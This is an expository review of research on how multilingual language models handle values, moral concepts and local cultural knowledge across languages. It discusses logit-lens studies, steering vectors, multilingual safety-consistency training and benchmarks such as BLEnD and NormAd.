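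GPT-4 sometimes answered the same question very differently in two languages. It said it would be nervous about confronting a friend in the friend's home when told in English that it lived in Japan, but called this "fun and exciting" when asked in Japanese. Its Japanese answer was about "facing off" against the friend, so it may have taken the verb to mean a contest. Eight volunteers rated the answers to 19 such questions and found that naming the country in English produced more appropriate answers than asking in Chinese or Japanese. *CULEMO* (2025), a later benchmark of emotions across cultures, points out that 19 questions is a narrow set.

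### Does a multilingual model work in English?

If values pass through English inside the model, that could explain why other languages' concepts drift towards it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for English in the models' middle layers with the logit lens, a method that turns a layer's representation into a word as if processing had already finished. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water" and "lake" appeared in the middle layers before *eau* and *lac* appeared in the last layers. When the models wrote in Mandarin, 71% of Gemma 2 27B's words passed through English in this way, compared with 55% of Llama's and 41% of those from Aya, a model trained on 23 languages.

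English vectors also steered the models towards a topic better than vectors from the language the models were writing in. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. Most of the study's 72 target words were not about values, although the set included words such as "good" and "bad".

Another explanation is that the middle layers represent concepts independently of any language, and that these concepts lie close to English words only because English dominates the training text. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes both views, and *Shared Doubt* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus. Patching experiments, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) builds on, provide evidence for shared concepts. In these experiments, researchers copy a concept's representation from a prompt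 in one language into the model's processing of a prompt in another. If the model then names the copied concept in the second prompt's language, it must be able to use the same representation in both languages.

How English-centred a model looks also depends on how it is measured. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) applied several methods to the same internal states. The logit lens gave English much more weight than a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. The training mix also mattered. English was more prominent in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Aya and Apertus.

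The intermediate language can also be a mix of English and other languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar readout to a model processing English recordings. About 53% of the leading words in the model's middle layers were English and 39% were Chinese. During a music clip, for example, "music" appeared alongside its Chinese, Spanish and German equivalents.

For value concepts, the word a probe finds matters less than the other concepts near it. A representation that reads as "fair" could still have the associations of the Swedish *rättvis*, including its close link to justice, and one that reads as *rättvis* could have only the English associations. A model's internal language is also separate from the language in which it writes out its reasoning, and the language of the written reasoning affected its verdicts on moral dilemmas.

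### Related languages are not always related cultures

Models also represent some pairs of languages more similarly than others. *Similarity All The Way Up* (Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin, July 2026) measured how similarly 12 older models represent text in each pair of 38 Indo-European languages, and built family trees from the results. The trees largely matched one that linguists had derived from shared word origins, with Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages in separate groups.

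Among eight of the models, those with a more accurate tree generally did better on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rakshit and colleagues argue that representing similar languages similarly helps a model apply what it learned in one to the other. Eight models are too few to rule out that more multilingual training improved both the trees and the scores.

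The study did not test value concepts, but Xu and colleagues found a comparable pattern for them. After they accounted for the amount of training text in each language, value vectors were more similar between languages with a common ancestry or similar grammar.

This kind of similarity is useful for grammar and inference but less reliable for values. For instance, models group Hindi with Urdu even though they use different scripts. Most Urdu speakers in Pakistan are Muslim and most Hindi speakers in India are Hindu, so a model that carried judgments about food or marriage from one language to the other could easily be wrong.

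### Separating fairness from general disapproval

A vector that contrasts good acts with bad ones may capture little more than disapproval. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by contrasting bad acts with other bad acts. For the fairness vector, they compared violations of fairness with violations of care, loyalty, authority and sanctity, or with breaches of social convention. In 14 models, the vectors distinguished the moral concerns in Reddit posts much as human labellers had. Steering with the vectors also shifted the models' moral judgments predictably.

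The scenarios and posts were in English, and translating them would not be enough to adapt the method to Chinese. The method uses breaches of convention as a non-moral comparison group, but most of the students in Shenyang judged spitting by the same standard as harm. Researchers would have to ask Chinese speakers which acts they consider breaches of convention but not of morality.

### Vectors from Chinese dilemmas

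As recently as March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* listed the transfer of moral steering vectors between languages as a question for future research. The newest evidence, from September 2026, starts from Chinese instead of English. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 values, including equality, justice, freedom and harmony, which match the Chinese government's official "core socialist values".

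The team took topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas about them, each with one option that upholds a value and one that conflicts with it. Students filtered the 19,200 dilemmas down to 14,400 and checked translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then responded to the dilemmas.

Support for the values depended on the language in some models. Mistral 7B agreed with the approved actions much less in Chinese than in English or Russian, and Llama 3.1 8B was least supportive in Arabic. Qwen3 8B was more consistent, choosing the approved option in 62% to 63% of dilemmas in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. The differences between values were larger, with about 70% support for justice and 55% to 58% for freedom.

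Vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas increased support for the approved actions in all five other languages. Transfer can therefore start from a language other than English, and what the vectors represent inside the models seems to be at least partly shared across languages.

What they share may be fairly general. The conflicting option always puts short-term or personal gain ahead of the value, so a vector for equality might mostly represent unselfishness. The labels also come from an official list of values and dilemmas generated by a model, not from the choices of ordinary Chinese speakers. The experiment in effect reverses the 2024 one, showing that one set of Chinese labels carries over to other languages.

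A better test would use dilemmas on which communities disagree, such as whether to divide a bonus equally or by effort. Researchers could build one vector from Chinese speakers' choices and another from English speakers' choices, then see which better predicts the choices of other Chinese speakers. Even if a model uses the same vector in both languages, it could still reach different verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared verdicts in six languages and found little evidence of a common value structure behind them.

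### Training for the same behaviour in every language

Some developers would rather remove differences between languages than preserve them, especially differences in safety. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for this. The model is given the same request in ten languages and penalised when its internal representations of the versions point in different directions. At the same time, ordinary safety training teaches it to prefer safe answers. The method needs translated requests but no translated answers, so safety training in English can carry over to languages that have no safety data of their own.

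To measure how far the representations agree, Bu and colleagues rescale each one to length 1, put them side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The penalty for a request is

−log(e^(σ₁/τ) / sum of e^(σⱼ/τ)),

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty responds. With two languages whose representations have a cosine of *c* (zero or above), the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). If the representations are at right angles, both values are 1. If they point the same way, the values are about 1.41 and 0, and with τ = 1 the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

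The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B responded safely to a set of test requests.

| Training | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93% | 94% | 53% | 6% | 12% | 60% |
| Safety training only | 99% | 96% | 71% | 7% | 17% | 66% |
| With the consistency penalty | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 96% |

Ordinary safety training hardly helped in Swahili or Kurdish, while the consistency penalty nearly closed the gap. Attacks designed to get round the model's safeguards also succeeded less often in five languages outside the training set, including Korean and Thai. Any loss of general ability was small and varied by model. Qwen's average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7, but Google's Gemma 2 9B improved from 49.3 to 54.6. The attack and knowledge tests might not show whether the models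 had also begun refusing harmless requests.

For dangerous requests, the argument for uniformity is convincing. A safety rate of 6% in Swahili reflects a failure of training rather than Swahili speakers' values, and it leaves them with a less safe product. *MPO* (2025) proposes another way to spread safety training from a dominant language and argues that doing so is reasonable because safety guidelines are universal principles. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training only in English was not enough even across 12 European languages.

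However, Bu and colleagues define consistency more broadly, as keeping the same "stance, tendency, or attribute" across languages, and they give "value stance" as an example alongside safety. This assumes that the translated requests mean the same thing, which is doubtful for value words. Suppose one user asks in English whether it was immoral to swear loudly on a bus, and another asks in Chinese whether it was *bu daode*. The consistency penalty would push the model to treat the questions alike. But Beijing students were far more likely to call loud public swearing *bu daode* than Canadians and Australians were to call it immoral, so a model that gave both users the same answer would probably misjudge how one group uses its word.

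Methods that use English as the standard make the problem worse. *LaCoMSA* (2026) rewards a model's answers in less common languages when their internal representations are close to those of the English answers. This can improve factual answers, but it could treat locally appropriate advice about a family quarrel as an error. *MPO* leaves alignment with different cultures' values to future work.

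Supporters of uniformity can reasonably reply that, even where communities legitimately differ, language is a poor guide to a person's values. Arabic speakers disagree with each other about religion and family, and someone who writes in Arabic may not want a more conservative answer than an English speaker would get. A model could give everyone the same default answer and adapt when users describe their situation. Critics can respond that the default leans Western, since models' unprompted survey answers tend to be closest to those of Western countries. A uniform default would spread that leaning more evenly across languages, and users would have to know about it before they could ask for something else.

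The two aims may be compatible. Bu and colleagues apply their penalty only to a projection of the model's representation, so differences between languages could survive in the rest of it. The model must keep some of these differences to answer in the right language, but it is unclear whether differences in values survive too. Researchers could measure, before and after consistency training, how well a model predicts Chinese speakers' use of *bu daode* and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. If its refusals improved and its predictions did not get worse, developers could enforce common safety rules without erasing what the model had learned about the word.

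## Tests of local customs and everyday knowledge

A model may also serve people badly because it doesn't know how they live, such as when they have dinner or what their schools serve for lunch. People seldom write such facts down, so for *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected them from local people in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages.

At least two native speakers from each place wrote questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. Their instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions and obvious stereotypes, and discouraged purely factual questions. The team dropped questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place then wrote up to three short answers to each question, without using search engines or AI. Four of the South Koreans answered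 "kimchi" and three answered "rice" when asked about food in school cafeterias.

A model's short answer counts as correct if it contains any answer that one of the five local people gave. This rule accepts rare answers but rejects good ones that none of the five thought of. It also makes some places easier than others, because there were about 4.4 acceptable answers per question for the United States and 2.6 for Ethiopia. That can't be the main reason for the gaps between countries, since Assam, in India, had the most acceptable answers (4.7) and models still did poorly on it.

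The gaps in 2024 were very large. The 16 models averaged 79% on the United States in English, 69% on Spain in Spanish, 21% on Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 83% on the United States and 26% on Ethiopia. It also scored 81% on South Korea but only 49% on North Korea, and often answered questions about the North as a South Korean would. (The North Korean answers are less reliable than the others, because three of the five people had spent less than half their lives there.)

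### Have the gaps closed?

Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, added 17 language-place pairs to BLEnD and held a competition. Their baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, with scores from 31% for Morocco in Arabic to 85% for Singapore in English. The winning team gave the newer GPT-5.2 relevant passages about each region and also averaged 59.5%, with almost the same range.

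The gaps between countries have nearly disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4.1 averaged 93% and scored 85% even on Morocco. But this format is much easier, because the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model may only need to recognise what sounds Irish to answer a question about Ireland. GPT-4.1 got 91% of the multiple-choice questions about Ireland right, but only 60% of the short-answer questions in English and 41% of those in Irish. *The Culture Within* likewise found that the large advantage of English-speaking countries in free answers shrank to at most 11 points in multiple choice, where one model showed no such advantage.

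The original BLEnD questions have become less useful for measuring progress. Some teams scored 100% on the questions about China and nearly 100% on those about Ethiopia. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that companies had trained their models on the published questions.

Some of the latest models have improved quickly on new questions. In *PUMA* (2026), a test about Poland that includes questions about images, Claude Fable 5 scored 62 on contemporary life, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. Fable still scored higher on Polish history and culture (76) and geography (85). *NaijaFacts* (2026) reports that eight models, including GPT-5.6, averaged about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain or the United States, even when all the questions were in English. Several of the eight were small models adapted to Nigerian languages, so the gap for GPT-5.6 alone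 may be smaller. Overall, the evidence from short answers suggests that the gaps have narrowed in places but haven't closed.

The most obvious cause is how much text is available in each language. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), models did better on questions drawn from English Wikipedia articles and on knowledge that had passed into English from another language. Of 108 questions based on Japanese articles, GPT-5 missed 79 under strict scoring. However, subjects with an English article may just be better known, and *WikiOriginQA* could not separate this from the effect of having more text.

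### When the local language lowers the score

The table shows that models score higher on questions about a place when asked in the local language for some languages, but much lower for others. All the scores are for short answers.

| Place and language | Model | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Spanish | GPT-4 | 79% | 68% |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | GPT-4 | 46% | 38% |
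| Ethiopia, Amharic | GPT-4 | 26% | 46% |
| France, French | GPT-4.1 | 79% | 67% |
| Japan, Japanese | GPT-4.1 | 66% | 54% |
| Ireland, Irish | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 60% |
| Morocco, Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 31% | 43% |

Myung and colleagues explain the pattern by how well a model handles each language. A model retrieves local knowledge more easily in a language it handles well, but poor command of the language outweighs this advantage. GPT-4's result in Hausa is an exception, since for languages with so little text, models generally did better when asked in English.

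The scoring probably adds to the differences in both directions. A dish has one name in French but may have several English descriptions, and a model that gives a different description from the expected one gets no credit. In languages whose words change form often, the scoring software fails to recognize correct answers. One team in the competition had people check its Persian answers, and they rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did. Bad scoring can't fully explain the Irish results, though, because a team that had several models debate their answers scored about 55% in both Irish and English.

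*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) measured cultural sensitivity instead of everyday knowledge, and found that prompts in English and in local languages both averaged 47.5%. Local languages did better for Spain, France and Germany, by 1 to 6 points, and English did better for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan, by 1 to 4 points. The paper's explanation is that much of the thoughtful commentary on non-European societies is in English. That may be right, but small differences across seven countries are weak evidence for it, and GPT-4.1's 12-point advantage in Japanese shows that English isn't generally the better language for asking about Japan.

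### Translated and locally written tests

BLEnD's questions are about the place where its respondents live. Many multilingual tests are instead translated from existing English ones, which is much cheaper. Global-MMLU is a careful example. It extends MMLU, a widely used English collection of exam questions, to 42 languages and marks the questions that depend on cultural knowledge. Models rank differently when they are scored only on those questions. INCLUDE, like BLEnD, does not rely on translating an English test. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) describes it as nearly 200,000 exam-style questions in 44 languages that target regional knowledge.

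A model could get a perfect score on a translated test and still fail every question about the places where the language is spoken. For example, BLEnD includes the question "Who is the most famous track and field athlete in the US?" If this were translated into Amharic, a model that reads Amharic and knows American athletes would get it right, and the point would count towards its Amharic score. If the question named Ethiopia instead, the model would have to know which runner Ethiopians consider the most famous.

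*NaijaFacts* makes it possible to estimate how much a translated test would overstate what a model can tell a Yorùbá speaker about Nigeria. The models scored 22 to 24 points lower in Yorùbá than in English on questions about Britain and the United States, but only 9 points lower on questions about Nigeria, which they knew less about even in English. If a model scored 80% on the United States in English, it would score about 57% on the same questions in Yorùbá, and this is the score a translated test would give. On Nigeria, the model would score about 50% in English and 41% in Yorùbá, so the translated test's score would be about 16 points too high.

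Scores on locally written tests are hard to compare across countries because nobody knows whether the questions are equally hard. If a model scores 60% on Polish questions and 50% on Nigerian ones, the Nigerian questions may be harder, just as survey averages may differ because a questionnaire lacks measurement equivalence. The same questions can't always be used everywhere, either. *NaijaFacts* gives the example of questions about a national census, which can't be asked about a country that has never held one. Its extension to 54 countries therefore keeps only the mix of topics and types of answer constant.

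BLEnD uses the same questions across countries and collects local answers. This makes countries easier to compare but leaves out the most distinctive customs, which fit only one place. For most of the languages added in 2026, the team translated the existing questions, so Irish speakers supplied the answers but didn't help choose what to ask about Ireland.

### The same act under different countries' norms

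Some tests ask a model to judge whether an act is acceptable in a particular country. NormAd, from 2025, does this with short stories set in 75 countries. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that even the best models did far worse on it than people, especially when the prompt did not state the relevant norm explicitly.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 150 everyday scenarios for each of 90 societies, and the researchers compared the ratings with survey data. The models made societies look more alike than they are, and did worst on African ones. Suppose, for example, that people rate singing on a bus at 2 out of 6 in one country and 5 out of 6 in another, and a model gives 3 and 4. The model ranks the two countries correctly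 but shrinks the difference between them from three points to one.

The researchers also left out the name of the society to see each model's default ratings. In three of the four models, these were closest to the model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth they were second closest. But the defaults weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A study that compares a model's default only with its own answers for each country could therefore easily mistake similarity to the model's ratings for the United States for similarity to Americans' views.

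*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models' default answers resemble even a picture of America. It measures how often a model changes its answer when the user adds "I am from…" and a country. If models assumed an American user, naming the United States should change the fewest answers, but it didn't for any model, and for two it changed the most. The figures for single countries are very uncertain, and the measure doesn't record the direction of a change. A model whose default was already close to ordinary American views might, for example, give a more stereotypically American answer when the user names the United States.

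### Which country a model chooses

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested the default more openly. They wrote 1,320 questions that named no country, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages. Each prompt told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. A second model then listed the countries the answers referred to. The eight models tested were mostly small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

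The language of the question had the largest effect. About two thirds of the answers concerned a country where that language is official, ranging from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. The share was 83% in Assamese and 31% in English, although English is official in many more countries. The models also gave answers about a wider range of places when the question was in a language with more text on the web.

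Among the remaining answers, Japan and the United States came up most often. Five models mentioned Japan more than the United States, two did the reverse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned each 1,493 times. The word "obsessed" in the paper's title overstates the general pattern, because answers in languages other than Japanese mentioned Japan only about 5 times per 100 questions. But answers in English mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 questions, nearly as often as they mentioned all the countries where English is an official language combined.

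Japan's prominence doesn't show that models think like Japanese people. Someone who has to choose a place and describe its traditional dances will look for a distinctive, well-known example, and Japan is an obvious one. On politics and history, Japan fell to third or fourth place.

*Location Not Found* (2026) tested models with questions whose answers depend on a place the question doesn't name, such as a request for "my international phone code". The models' main default was the United States. A measure of bias towards it reached 0.23 to 0.30 for questions about language and the state, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture. Models may therefore tend to use Japan as an example but assume the United States when a question names no place. The assumption matters more to users, since someone who reads about Japanese dances at least knows which country the answer is about.

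In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), models used the language of a question to infer which country's institutions applied. A Spanish speaker in Texas who asks about eviction in Spanish could therefore get an answer based on the law of Spain rather than Texas law.

To find out when the skew develops, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries with normalised entropy,

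entropy = −(sum of pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where pᵢ is country *i*'s share of the references and *n* is the number of countries. The value is 1 if four countries have 25% each, and about 0.42 if one has 85% and the others 5% each.

For OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published each stage of training, entropy was 0.84 after the initial training on text. It fell to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and was 0.64 in the final version. Meanwhile, the number of countries mentioned rose from 102 to 158, so the final model named more countries but concentrated more heavily on a few. Almost all the other models also came to spread their mentions less evenly, and *Location Not Found* reports more bias towards the United States after such training.

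The skew doesn't begin with fine-tuning, though, since the United States was already prominent before it. Part of the change may come from how the model handles requests before fine-tuning, when it only predicts text. The comparison also used only English questions, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning has the same effect on answers in, say, Hausa.

### Knowing a norm and sharing it

A model could answer every question in these tests correctly without organising its concepts as local people do. Suppose it has learned that Beijing students are more likely to apply *bu daode* ("immoral") to spitting in the street than to killing. It can then answer any test question about those two acts. But if a user asks whether the word applies to something the model hasn't learned about, such as playing videos aloud on a train, it may still judge by how harmful the act is, as English speakers tend to, and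 answer wrongly.

A person can also share a community's concepts without knowing much about its daily life. Someone who left Kano at twelve may use Hausa value words just as people there do but have no idea what office workers there now eat for lunch. Even people who had spent most of their lives in Northern Nigeria gave almost two "I don't know" responses per BLEnD question, on top of the answers the team collected. Across all the places, only about three of the five people gave the most common answer to a question. People who fail a question about their community still belong to it. A model might likewise learn a community's associations from its novels and forums while missing many facts about its daily life.

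Running both kinds of test on the same models would show whether the BLEnD quiz could substitute for the harder measurements. It could if the models with the best BLEnD scores for China also matched Chinese speakers most closely in odd-one-out tasks and in judging unfamiliar acts. The relationship may be weak, though, because models often state a fact correctly when asked but fail to apply it in other tasks.

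One reply is that, for most users, it is enough for a model to know local norms without sharing them. Someone planning a wedding meal in the Basque Country needs to know what the guests will expect, and a well-informed foreign caterer could help. Some users also don't want a model that shares the norms around them. A woman who disagrees with her family about marriage may want an accurate account of what her relatives will think, without being pressured to agree.

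This reply is convincing when the model has the local knowledge and uses it, but often it lacks the knowledge or doesn't use it. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* argues that impressive language coverage hasn't made AI reliable in local communities, and mentions mistranslated medical and agricultural advice. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, note that models often give English-centred answers even when writing in other languages. Their title suggests that the local knowledge is still there and that developers can bring it out. Until they do, as *The Culture Within* points out, users outside English-speaking countries have to supply context that users in those countries can leave out.

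Another objection is that quizzes reduce culture to a list of facts. BLEnD's short-answer questions partly avoid this by accepting several answers, but its multiple-choice questions treat the most popular answer as the only correct one. In the 2026 competition, the team that came third in multiple choice had told its models to favour nationally prominent norms where regions differ. That instruction makes sense for winning the competition but is a poor way to help someone from a region with different norms. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that defining cultures by national borders is narrower than the anthropological definition.

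A model that knows only a few facts about a culture can also caricature it. GPT-4 often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous dish from the region, regardless of the question. A quiz can expose this, because *seblak* is the wrong answer to most questions about breakfast or school lunches. But a quiz is much less able to show that a model with the right answers understands what the meals mean to the people who eat them.
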